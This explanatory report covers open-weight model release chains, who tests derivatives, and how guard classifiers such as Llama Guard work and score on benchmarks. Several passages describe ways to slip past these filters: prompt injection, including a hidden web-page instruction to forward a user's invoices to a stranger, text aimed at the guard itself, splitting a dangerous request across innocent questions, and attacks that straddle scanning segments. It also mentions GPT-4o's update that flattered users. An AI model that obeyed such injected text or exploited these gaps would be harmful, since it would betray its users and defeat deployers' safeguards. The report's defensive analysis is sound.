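# Llama Guard, open-weight models and whether downstream testing catches defects

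## Open-weight models and who is expected to test them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model answers. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own hardware and change it. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all Chinese, among the most capable open-weight models as of September 2026. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind also publish open-weight models. Open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones, though perhaps not by much. Hedlin cites a July estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, that they are four to seven months behind in cyber capability.

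The organisation that trains and releases the weights is the upstream developer. Anyone who fine-tunes them (trains them further on new data), repackages them or builds a product on them is a downstream developer. Upstream developers commonly advise downstream developers to add safeguards and run their own tests. This advice is important because the upstream developer has very little power to intervene once the weights are released.

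### What a release contains

In ordinary software, "open source" means that anyone can read the source code, change it and rebuild the program. For AI, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Open-weight releases usually include only the parameters. In its comparison of open-source AI and open-weight models, the initiative marks the training code and training data of open-weight models as not shared.

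Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released in August 2026 under a permissive licence, is a fair example. Developers publish a model card with a model to state its uses, tests and limits. *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's card for one set of files, lists the number of layers, dozens of benchmark scores and the exact commands for running the model. It has only one sentence on the training data, which says that outside vendors and Meta staff curated public data, data from third parties, and information from Meta's own products and services.

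Models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). The paper draws on the site's full download history.

Someone who finds a fault in open-source software can often point to the line that causes it. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as "only the finished artifact" and argues that reviewers who hold them are left observing outputs. This slightly understates the value of weights, since anyone who has them can also examine the model's internal workings and retrain it, which customers of a hosted service cannot do. But reviewers still cannot look up which training examples produced a fault, or rerun the training without them.

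### From upstream developer to product

Weights rarely go straight from their maker to the person who uses them. Meta put Muse Glimmer on Hugging Face in several packages. Meta's *Muse Glimmer* page lists full-precision weights for fine-tuning and research, compressed files for a program called llama.cpp, builds for running on a device, and a small companion model that speeds up the main one. Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning tools, then published its own compressed files as *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*. A company that wants a chatbot can build it on any of these or on somebody's fine-tuned version.

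A derivative model is one made from released weights by fine-tuning, merging (combining the weights of several models) or compression. The usual form of compression is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Meta reports that its two quantised builds lose an average of 0.2% and 1.0% in accuracy across 15 common benchmarks. A company that wants to know whether the compressed model still refuses harmful requests would have to measure that separately.

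Chains of derivative models can get long. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced the descendants of IBM's language model Granite 3.1. It had 18 direct derivatives, of which five were fine-tunes and 13 were quantised copies. Only two of the 18 had derivatives of their own, but the family came to 147 models over five generations. Accounts that republish models also receive many of the downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that, among models created in the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community had the largest share of downloads (16.4%). This account republishes other developers' models in compressed form. DeepSeek, which trains its own models, came second with 9.6%.

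Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative model's card tends to be shorter than its parent's and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text. A third of the 1.86 million models in their data had no card. Hugging Face has a field for naming a model's parent, but filling it in is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on tracing models' ancestry, puts the number of model repositories on the site at 2.9 million in July 2026 and cites a measurement that more than 60% of models there have no documented parent. A downstream developer may therefore inherit a defect without knowing where it came from.

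### Hosted models, and where the duty to test falls

A hosted model stays on its provider's servers and customers use it over the internet, so the provider can filter every prompt and reply, watch for misuse and close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* uses Anthropic to explain how hosted models differ from open-weight ones. Anthropic banned accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development.

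The provider can also change the model for everyone at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, which cannot be rolled back in this way. An upstream developer can take the files down or publish a safer replacement. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends both as ways to slow the spread of a harmful model, but copies already on other people's machines keep working.

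Upstream developers can ship a filter alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model can switch it off. The institute still thinks such filters are worth having because they help prevent accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and because they give downstream developers a ready-made part to build into products. Those developers don't want to disable the filter, but they need to know whether it works in their product with their version of the model.

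Upstream developers mostly hand that question to them. Meta strongly recommends deploying Muse Glimmer only as part of a larger system with additional guardrails, and advises developers to build evaluation datasets for their own use case. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* documentation repeats the instruction to deployers in a single sentence. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn enterprises in joint guidance that they may have to supply the controls a provider would otherwise run, as Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, likewise holds the deploying business responsible, in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*

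It is reasonable to expect deployers to test, because Meta cannot know whether a given copy of Muse Glimmer will answer patients or sort invoices, and those uses need different tests. But deployers also expect the developer to have done some of the work. Zico Kolter, chief scientist of the AI safety company Gray Swan, says in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that a third party hosting an open-weight model wants to know that "by default, it has reasonable alignment built in". If each side relies on the other to test, some tests will not happen. Even careful testing by the developer can leave a gap. For common uses such as chatbots, Meta evaluated Muse Glimmer together with safeguards that filter the prompt and the response, so a company that deploys the weights alone is running a different system from the one Meta tested.

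### Guard models and how to score them

The usual safeguard is a guard model, a separate classifier that reads a prompt or a reply and labels it safe or unsafe under a written policy, such as a list of forbidden subjects. Llama Guard is a prominent family of guard models that Meta publishes with open weights. A product can run the guard model on the user's prompt before the main model answers (input filtering), on the answer before the user sees it (output filtering), or on both. Llama Guard is itself a language model, and a developer can turn its label into a score and choose the threshold above which the product treats a prompt or answer as unsafe.

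Suppose a guard model reads 100 prompts, of which human reviewers have judged 20 unsafe and 80 safe, with this result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Truly safe | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Recall is the share of truly unsafe items that the guard model flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of safe items that it wrongly flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly unsafe, here 16 of 24, or 67%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.73. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a guard model cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything in a mostly safe set.

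Lowering the threshold makes the guard model flag more items, so recall and the false positive rate both rise or stay level. Precision and F1 also depend on how common unsafe items are. In a product with mostly well-behaved users, only one prompt in 100 might be unsafe. At the same 80% recall and 10% false positive rate, the guard model would then flag 80 of the 100 unsafe prompts and 990 of the 9,900 safe ones in a set of 10,000. Precision would drop to about 7% and F1 to 0.14, even though the guard model had not changed. A downstream developer can therefore learn little from a published F1 without knowing the mix of safe and unsafe items used to calculate it.

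### Packaging defects and behaviour defects

Packaging defects are defects in the files and code around the weights, such as the tokenizer that cuts text into pieces, the file format and the loading code. A common source is the chat template, a short script that arranges a conversation into the single stretch of text the model expects. Muse Glimmer accepts a line in its instructions that sets how much it reasons before answering. The template in Meta's early compressed files failed to translate a widely used wording of that line into the wording the model had learned, and it could add a second line of its own. A developer who asked for light reasoning might therefore send a prompt that also asked for heavy reasoning. Meta corrected the template, which is about 10,000 characters long, and told users to download the files again, a download of some 17 gigabytes or more.

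Packaging defects can be a security risk. Researchers at F5 Labs, whose work Help Net Security also reports, note that developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a format that can run arbitrary code when someone loads an untrusted file.

A behaviour defect is an unwanted pattern in what a model says or does, such as GPT-4o's flattery, and it lies in the weights. A model can praise a bad plan even when its files are intact and its software runs without error. Developers can't fix this by deleting a line, as they might in ordinary code, so repair generally means more training. For an open-weight model, every downstream developer then has to download the new weights and, if they had fine-tuned the old ones, fine-tune again.

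Packaging defects and behaviour defects can look alike from the outside. Meta warns that llama.cpp's server divides its working memory among simultaneous requests, and that a request which runs out of room returns no answer and no error message. An automatic test then records a wrong answer, and the tester may blame the model when the cause is a setting. The distinction matters for the comparison with open-source software because a packaging defect is almost an ordinary software bug, in that people can read the template, see the mistake and correct it. If having many reviewers speeds up repair anywhere in open-weight models, it should do so for packaging defects, and behaviour defects are the harder test of that idea.

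### Discovery, report, repair, adoption

A defect goes through four stages between its release and when users stop running it: discovery, reporting, repair and adoption. Discovery ends when someone notices the defect, and reporting ends when someone who can act on it learns of it. Repair ends when a corrected version exists, and adoption ends when users have moved to that version. A single figure for "time to fix" can be misleading, since a project may repair a defect within a day and still have users running the old version for years.

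Open-weight models present particular difficulties in discovering, reporting and repairing defects, and in getting fixes adopted. Discovery is slower because thousands of separate deployers hold the records of what goes wrong in use, and Tan and colleagues note that such data is hard to pool. Reports may not reach the right developer when a derivative model has no documented parent. Outsiders can repair a template, but the Open Source Initiative argues that without the training code and data they can contribute little beyond superficial fine-tuning. As for adoption, even Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter in favour of open weights, concedes that modified versions are difficult to trace.

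Two questions follow. Do downstream developers' tests catch the defects in their models, including those their own fine-tuning introduces? And does a defect in an open-weight model move through all four stages under outside scrutiny as quickly as one in open-source software? The answers may differ, because a company might catch a defect in its own tests, block the bad outputs with a guard model and never tell anyone. That would make its customers safer but not other users of the same weights.

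## How Llama Guard and similar classifiers work

Llama Guard is a language model that Meta fine-tuned to check a conversation against a policy, both given as input. It generates the word "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds the codes of the categories that the text violates. Many other guard models keep most of this design and change one part, such as the form of the policy or how the model arrives at its label.

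### One exchange, step by step

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the first version, uses the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America. The chatbot tells the user to steal one from the zoo.

Before the guard model can label either message, the product's software must build it a prompt, separate from the one the chatbot received. This prompt has four parts: the task (checking either the user's messages or the chatbot's), the policy (a numbered list of categories, with or without descriptions), the conversation, and the required answer format. Plain-text tags mark where the policy and the conversation begin and end.

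Meta's *Llama Guard 4*, the documentation for the current version, requires the software to leave out the chatbot's reply when checking the user's question. When checking the reply, the software must include both, since a reply like "yes, twice a day" is hard to judge without its question. In both cases, the instruction in the prompt is to judge only the last message from the side being checked.

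The software therefore runs the guard model twice on the tiger exchange. The first run produces "safe", because there is nothing wrong with asking how to buy a tiger. The second produces "unsafe" and, on a new line, the code for criminal planning. The guard model only produces these labels, so the developer has to write the code that blocks the reply, substitutes a stock refusal or records the event for someone to look at later.

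### From a word to a score

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit makes a token more likely to come next. In the first Llama Guard, "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so the first token it generates is the verdict, and the category codes come afterwards.

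A developer can read the probabilities at that first step instead of waiting for the word. Meta explains in its *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card that it uses the first token's probability as the "unsafe" score and then applies a threshold. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, write out a common form of the calculation, which ignores every token except the two that matter. If u is the logit for "unsafe" and s is the logit for "safe", the score is

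p = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s))

and the product treats the text as unsafe if p ≥ t, where t is the threshold.

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(u) gives p = 1 / (1 + exp(s − u)), so the score depends only on the gap between the two logits. The score is 0.5 when the logits are equal and about 0.27 when the logit for "safe" is higher by one. Software that picks the more likely of the two words is in effect using a threshold of 0.5, so it would let a text that scores 0.27 through. A developer who set the threshold at 0.2 would catch that text, but would also flag more texts that are harmless.

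Some tools don't expose the score. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* page documents a wrapper that returns the verdict and the category codes but no score, so a developer who relies on it can't adjust the threshold.

The score covers the whole policy. To get a score for one category, Inan and colleagues put only that category in the prompt and ran the model again. A developer could use this to set a lower threshold for self-harm than for defamation, but a policy with 14 categories would need 14 runs for each message.

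### How Meta trained the first version

Inan and colleagues took the first human message from conversations in a dataset that Anthropic had collected on harmlessness. They used one of Meta's internal Llama models to write new replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team, people who look for ways to make models misbehave, then labelled every prompt and every reply as safe or unsafe and gave it a category. This produced 13,997 prompts with their replies, three quarters of which were used for training and the rest for testing.

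The team built Llama Guard on the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, choosing the smallest model in the family to keep running costs down. Training took 500 steps, about one pass through the data, on a single machine with eight GPUs.

The policy had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The examples were spread very unevenly, with 3,915 prompts for criminal planning and 89 for suicide and self-harm. After the split, about 67 of those 89 were left for training. A company building a mental-health product on this version would have had good reason to run its own tests on that category.

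Meta's team also altered the training examples to encourage the model to apply whatever list of categories it received. In some examples, they removed categories that the text did not violate. In others, they removed every category that the text did violate and changed the label to "safe", deliberately training the model to label harmful text as safe when nothing in the policy covers it. They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorise them.

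This training makes the policy editable. A developer can put new category names and descriptions in the prompt (zero-shot prompting), or add two to four examples for each category (few-shot prompting), including some safe texts that look unsafe. Neither method changes the weights. Inan and colleagues tried both on a dataset labelled under OpenAI's moderation policy and found that new categories helped a little and examples helped more.

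The original policy still affected the results. OpenAI's dataset separates hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence, while Llama Guard's training had put all three in one category. The model did worse when it had to name the category than when it only had to decide whether a text was unsafe. Further fine-tuning is the more thorough remedy. After fine-tuning on a fifth of the training data in ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and a chatbot, Llama Guard did about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of it.

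### From Llama Guard 2 to Llama Guard 4

Meta has released four main versions.

| Version | Released | Built from | Parameters | Policy | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 6 categories | English text |
| Llama Guard 2 | April 2024 | Llama 3 | 8 billion | Broader than the first | Text |
| Llama Guard 3 | July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 14 categories | Text in eight languages |
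| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 12 billion | 14 categories | Text in eight languages, or text with images |

Meta announced the second version in its *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), and OpenRouter's *LlamaGuard 2 8B* listing gives its size and base model. Llama Guard 3 also came in a one-billion-parameter size for phones and similar devices and an 11-billion-parameter size that could take images. The eight languages are English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai.

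The 14 categories of Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 build on a taxonomy of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Meta hoped that a shared taxonomy would make guard models easier to compare, because each one tends to do best on test data labelled under its own policy. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, which reproduces much of Meta's model card, lists these categories:

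- S1 to S4: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation
- S5 to S8: defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property
- S9 to S12: indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content
- S13 and S14: elections, code interpreter abuse

Meta added the last category itself. It covers attempts to misuse a tool that runs code, for example by breaking out of its sandbox, and applies only to text.

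Some of these categories would cause problems for legitimate products. Specialised advice includes any specialised financial, medical or legal advice, so the default policy may flag the most useful answers from a chatbot for hospital patients. Its developer would have to remove or rewrite that category. Meta's descriptions of the categories also vary. Under sexual content, the model card lists only erotica, while the documentation also lists depictions of nude adults. The description goes into the prompt, so developers who copy different versions may get different results.

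Llama Guard 4 handles text and several images in one model. Meta made it by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model. Each mixture-of-experts layer in Scout has 17 blocks of weights called experts. One shared expert processes every token, and a router selects which of the 16 others, called routed experts, also process it. Meta deleted the routers and routed experts and kept the shared experts, which left a dense model small enough to run on a single GPU.

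Meta did no further pre-training after removing the routed experts. The shared expert had been trained alongside them, so the safety training that followed probably had to make up for their absence as well as teach the model the safety policy. For that training, Meta combined the training data for the text and image versions of Llama Guard 3. According to project-free-llama's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a re-upload of the model with Meta's card, Meta added examples with several images, mostly two to five, and multilingual text that was either written by people or translated from English. About three quarters of the mixture was text only. Meta's documentation still advises developers to use English for text submitted with an image.

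Meta does not appear to have released a successor to Llama Guard 4. In August 2026 its developer site already covered Muse Glimmer and still listed Llama Guard 4 among its current models. In the Muse Glimmer card, Meta does not name the safeguards it used in its evaluations, so a company deploying the model can't reproduce that set-up from the card. The company could use Llama Guard 4, which can label text from any model, but Meta describes it in its documentation as a match for the Llama 3 and Llama 4 lines.

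### Filtering the prompt or the answer

Input filtering saves computation by stopping an unsafe prompt before the main model processes it. Output filtering lets the main model respond first, so a good response to an unsafe prompt can still reach the user. If someone asks how to make a bomb and the chatbot declines and explains why, an output filter can let the refusal through, whereas an input filter would have blocked the question and shown a stock message.

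In the model card that NVIDIA reproduces, Meta reports that in some internal tests input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did but also raised the overall refusal rate more, though it says other developers' results may differ. This trade-off is unsurprising, because a prompt often leaves the user's purpose unclear and an input filter has to label it before the main model responds. Many of the extra refusals may therefore be to questions that the main model would have answered safely.

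Input filtering can also miss things that output filtering catches. An input filter correctly passes the tiger question, because the harm is in the reply. The category descriptions in the card also suit output filtering better. They all begin with "Responses that", so when the guard model checks a prompt, it has to apply a description of bad answers to a question.

Meta notes that using both filters gives additional security, but it also gives two chances to block something harmless. If each filter wrongly flagged 10% of harmless exchanges and their mistakes were independent, the pair would block 19% of them (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). In practice, the filters would probably tend to make mistakes on the same exchanges, so the figure would be between 10% and 19%. The separate error rates don't determine the combined one, so a developer would need to test the filters together to find it.

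### Prompt Guard 2 looks for attacks

Meta released Llama Guard 4 and the similarly named Llama Prompt Guard 2 on the same day, SecurityWeek reported. Meta's documentation describes Llama Prompt Guard 2 as a pair of small models that check for two types of attempt to manipulate the main model. A jailbreak is an instruction designed to override a model's safety training. In a prompt injection, text from an untrusted source, such as a web page or an email, causes the model to follow instructions that its developer did not intend.

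A plain request for bomb-making instructions is harmful but contains no trick, so Llama Guard is the classifier meant to catch it. Prompt Guard 2 is meant to catch tricks, such as a hidden instruction in a web page for an assistant to forward the user's invoices to a stranger. That instruction may contain nothing that Llama Guard's policy forbids, so a product that reads outside documents may well need both classifiers.

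Prompt Guard 2's two models, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, belong to the BERT family, which produces labels instead of generating text. They label a piece of text "benign" or "malicious" without needing a policy or special format. The larger model's training included attacks in languages other than English. Both models can process only 512 tokens at a time, about a page of text, so Meta recommends splitting longer text into segments and scanning them in parallel. An attack that straddles two segments could be harder to detect.

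Llama Guard can itself be attacked. The conversation it checks is part of its prompt, so a user can write text aimed at the guard model as well as at the chatbot. Meta acknowledges in the model card that prompt injection could bypass or alter Llama Guard 4's intended use, and refers developers to Prompt Guard 2.

### Other ways to build a guard model

Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and outputs one of two words, plus some codes. One alternative is a small encoder, a model that reads the whole text at once and turns it into a list of numbers. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) presents LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters. Three small classifiers, called heads, use the encoder's output to label whether the request is harmful, whether the reply complied with it, and whether the reply is harmful. This takes a single pass and no text generation. But the labels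 are fixed in training and the prompt has no place for a policy, so a developer who wants a different definition of harm has to retrain the model.

Other guards, such as GuardReasoner and ThinkGuard, write out an explanation before they produce a label, on the theory that working through a case improves the decision. Na tested this by training the same Llama model on the same 127,465 examples, once with the reasoning and once with only the labels, and found almost no difference in F1. When Na had a reasoning guard regenerate its explanation, the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs, which suggests that the verdict was usually fixed before the explanation began. Reasoning also took about 100 times as much computation as running the small encoder.

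Na's main comparison used small models, and Na concedes that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to improve results. A written explanation can also help a person reviewing a blocked message, though less so if it didn't influence the verdict. However, Na found that the reasoning guard's scores bunched up near zero and one, which leaves little room to balance recall against false positives by adjusting the threshold.

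Some newer guards are designed to follow a policy that the developer writes when using the model. Llama Guard also accepts a new policy in its prompt, but it was trained mainly on one taxonomy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes open-weight models that reason from the developer's policy and can label a user's message, a reply or a whole chat. They are based on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained to label content under a policy, rewarding consistent judgments, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports. In its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI says that the models can be slow and expensive to run, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform them.

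Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, from August 2026, presents a cheaper way to do something similar. The developer writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether the content promotes physical violence. The model then compares the logits for "yes" and "no", as Llama Guard does for "unsafe" and "safe". To teach Shieldstral to follow unfamiliar policies, Mistral AI had another model rewrite safe texts so that each broke one rule but not a very similar one. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* puts the training set at about 54.1 million examples, nearly 4,000 times as many as the first Llama Guard had.

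Labeling text only "safe" or "unsafe" is a limitation because platforms differ in what they allow. Ding and colleagues point out that X allows consensual adult content if the user labels it properly, while some Reddit communities don't allow sexual content at all. Lowering the threshold is an unreliable way to make a guard model enforce a stricter policy, because the model's score, p, reflects how confident it is that a text is unsafe under the policy it learned, not how serious the violation is. A mild insult can therefore score higher than a dangerous chemistry question. Even when Ding and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each level of strictness, existing guard models did much worse at some levels than at others.

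Qwen (2025) addresses part of this problem with Qwen3Guard, which gives a prompt or reply a risk level as well as a category. Qwen also designed it to check a reply as the main model generates it, so that a product could stop an unsafe reply partway through. Ordinary output filtering has to wait for the full reply or risk showing the user something unsafe.

Ding and colleagues built FlexGuard, a guard model that produces a risk score from 0 to 100 meant to track severity. They had a strong language model score the training examples against a written rubric, then adjusted the scores to agree with the examples' existing safe and unsafe labels. They trained FlexGuard first to imitate these scores and then with reinforcement learning, which gave a higher reward the closer its score was to the target. A strict product flags anything scoring 20 or more, a moderate one 40 or more, and a loose one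 60 or more. Developers can also use a small set of labelled examples to choose the threshold.

Guards for AI agents must check actions as well as words. An agent can use tools to run commands, send messages or delete files, and these actions can do harm without any hateful or violent language. Llama Guard's category for code interpreter abuse covers only a small part of this risk. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* describes a family of open-source guards with a taxonomy of 185 risks, including theft of credentials and other sensitive information, misuse of tools, and requests that waste computing resources. The guards have two modes. One produces written reasoning for auditors. The other feeds the model's internal representation of the text to many small heads at once and takes 45 to 57 milliseconds, which is fast enough to check an agent's actions as it works. A team can add a category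 by training one new head without changing the rest of the model.

### What the design leaves out

Llama Guard would make some errors even if it applied its policy perfectly to the text it is given, in part because some judgments depend on facts it does not know. A reply that gives the wrong date for an election belongs in the elections category, but a model that cannot look up the date must rely on its training data. Meta says defamation and intellectual property present the same problem, and recommends more complex systems for products where these categories matter a great deal.

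Another is harm that builds up over a conversation, as when a user splits a dangerous request into ten questions that each look innocent. Llama Guard 4's prompt can include the earlier messages, which gives the model some chance of spotting the pattern, but it is instructed to assess only the last one. The first version was less equipped to spot such patterns because its training prompts were all opening messages. Meta used some longer conversations in training Llama Guard 3. However, the developer's software may not pass earlier messages to the guard model. The wrapper that Mozilla.ai documents accepts one prompt and one reply, so the developer would have to include the earlier messages in the same text.

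Finally, a guard model doesn't help with problems that its policy doesn't mention. None of the 14 default categories covers flattery, so Llama Guard 4 could correctly label a reply "safe" when it praises a terrible business plan. It could also correctly give that label to a reply that invents a refund policy or contains code that doesn't work. A developer would have to suspect one of these defects before writing a category for it, and would then need to check that the guard model can apply that category.

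## Benchmark results for guard models

Llama Guard 4 makes many mistakes even in the categories its policy covers. In Meta's test on English text, it flagged 69% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones, for an F1 score of 61%. Researchers outside Meta published at least four comparisons of guard models in 2026, but none of these four gives a score for Llama Guard 4. Developers therefore have to start with Meta's figures to judge the current version's accuracy.

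### Meta's results for Llama Guard 4

Meta ran Llama Guard 4 as an output filter on an in-house test set. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* reproduces the results as four unlabeled rows of percentages, but the copy of Meta's model card that project-free-llama uploaded still has the labels. The numbers in brackets are changes in percentage points from Llama Guard 3 or, for images, from the vision version of Llama Guard 3.

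| Material | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% (+4) | 11% (−3) | 61% (+8) |
| Text in seven other languages | 43% (−2) | 3% (−1) | 51% (0) |
| One image | 41% (+10) | 9% (0) | 38% (+8) |
| Several images | 61% (+20) | 9% (−1) | 52% (+17) |

In the seven other languages, Llama Guard 4 missed 57% of unsafe replies, slightly more than its predecessor. It wrongly flagged only 3% of safe replies, so it seems to flag fewer replies of both kinds in those languages. A developer with French or Thai users might catch more unsafe replies by lowering the threshold, but would also get more false alarms.

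The 20-point gain in tests with several images is partly due to how Meta ran the comparison. The vision version of Llama Guard 3 accepts only one image, so Meta gave it the last image of each set. If the harmful image came earlier, the older model never received it.

The table also averages over a lot of variation. The English and image rows give equal weight to each of the first 13 categories and leave out code interpreter abuse. The same average could come from 95% recall for weapons and 40% for defamation, or the reverse. The multilingual row averages over languages, so it could hide one in which the guard barely works. NVIDIA lists the test set's collection method, labelling method and properties as undisclosed. Meta reasonably left other companies' guards out of the comparison because they follow different policies, but this leaves no outside reference point for judging how hard the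 test was.

The newer single-image test may have been quite hard. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*, a catalogue listing for the older vision model, gives F1 scores from 0.70 for child exploitation to 0.995 for indiscriminate weapons, with a mean of about 0.88 across 13 categories. The same model scores about 30% on the newer test, calculated by subtracting the gain in the table above from Llama Guard 4's 38%. The difference probably comes mostly from the test items and their mix of safe and unsafe content. Anyone who compared the old model's 0.88 with the new model's 38% would wrongly conclude that Meta had made its guard much worse.

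Inan and colleagues reported that the first Llama Guard scored 0.945 on prompts and 0.953 on replies in Meta's own test, but 0.626 on ToxicChat. These scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

### What the base rate does to these figures

Meta does not publish this test's base rate, the share of items that are truly unsafe, but the English figures allow a rough estimate. An F1 of 61% and a recall of 69% imply a precision of about 55%. With a false positive rate of 11%, that precision would require about one reply in six to be unsafe. The estimate is loose because Meta averaged each figure over categories, but most products probably still have a much lower base rate.

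Suppose a chatbot sends 10,000 replies, and Llama Guard 4 performs exactly as it did in Meta's English test.

| | 1% of replies unsafe | 10% of replies unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies caught | 69 | 690 |
| Unsafe replies missed | 31 | 310 |
| Safe replies wrongly flagged | 1,089 | 990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 6% | 41% |
| F1 | 0.11 | 0.51 |

At a base rate of 1% unsafe replies, a product that blocks every flagged reply would block more than one reply in nine, and nearly all of the blocked replies would be safe. If the company sends flagged replies to human reviewers instead, they would read about 17 for each unsafe one they found. At this rate, the guard's flags are close to useless as grounds for actions such as suspending a user's account. At a base rate of 10%, reviewers would read between two and three flagged replies for each unsafe one.

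In the first column, the guard still reduces the share of unsafe replies from 1% before filtering to 0.35% of the 8,842 replies it lets through. Whether this reduction justifies wrongly blocking 1,089 replies depends on the harm. A company might accept that many errors to block instructions on making weapons, but not to block mild insults.

If 1% of replies are unsafe and the guard still catches 69% of them, at least half its flags will be correct only if it wrongly flags no more than 0.7% of safe replies. Meta does not report how Llama Guard 4 performs at a false positive rate that low.

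### Residual harm

A developer who knows how often the main model produces unsafe replies can estimate how many will get past the guard. If h is the model's unsafe rate and R is the guard's recall, then

residual harm = h × (1 − R)

With h at 1% and R at 69%, the formula gives 0.31% of all replies, which matches the 31 missed replies in the table. The formula is attractive because the developer can take h from a safety evaluation of the model and R from the guard's model card. It also seems to imply that any improvement in the model reduces harm in the product proportionally, so that halving h would halve the residual harm.

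This only works if the guard catches 69% of the unsafe replies that this model produces. It may not, because the model and the guard can do badly on the same cases. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous requests, of which 900 are plain and 100 are obscure. The guard catches 75% of unsafe replies to the plain requests and 15% of unsafe replies to the obscure ones, for an overall recall of 69%. A model with no safety training answers all 1,000, and the guard misses 310 of the answers, which matches the formula.

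Suppose the developer trains the model to refuse, and it learns to refuse all the plain requests but none of the obscure ones. Its unsafe rate falls by 90%, so the formula predicts 31 missed replies. The guard actually misses 85, because the only unsafe replies left are the kind it often misses. The product is much safer, but nearly three times as many unsafe replies get through as the developer expected.

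There is some reason to expect this overlap when a product pairs Llama Guard 4 with a Llama 4 model. Meta made the guard by pruning Llama 4 Scout, and acknowledges in the model card that gaps in the training data may limit the guard's judgment. The same gap could keep the main model from recognising a dangerous request and the guard from recognising the dangerous answer. A guard from another company might have different gaps, though much of the public training data for guards is the same. The safest course is to measure R on unsafe replies from the product's own model, and again whenever that model changes.

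### Low false positive rates and noisy labels

F1 is a poor guide to how a guard performs when the developer can tolerate very few false alarms. Na, who developed LeanGuard, tested it on public benchmarks built by other groups. Its average F1 was 82.9, close to the 82.1 scored by the reasoning guard GuardReasoner-1B. Na then compared LeanGuard with a reasoning guard, setting thresholds so that each wrongly flagged 1% of safe items. LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the unsafe items, and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%.

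In the example of 10,000 replies, 1% of them unsafe, LeanGuard would catch 45 of the 100 unsafe replies and raise 99 false alarms, so about 31% of its flags would be right. The reasoning guard would catch 10 with the same number of false alarms. The comparison with Llama Guard 4's 6% is only rough because the test sets differ.

Recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on how the guard ranks the items, so rescaling the reasoning guard's scores would not improve it, but extracting the scores differently might. Na used the probability of the word that states the verdict as the score, and lists this as a limitation.

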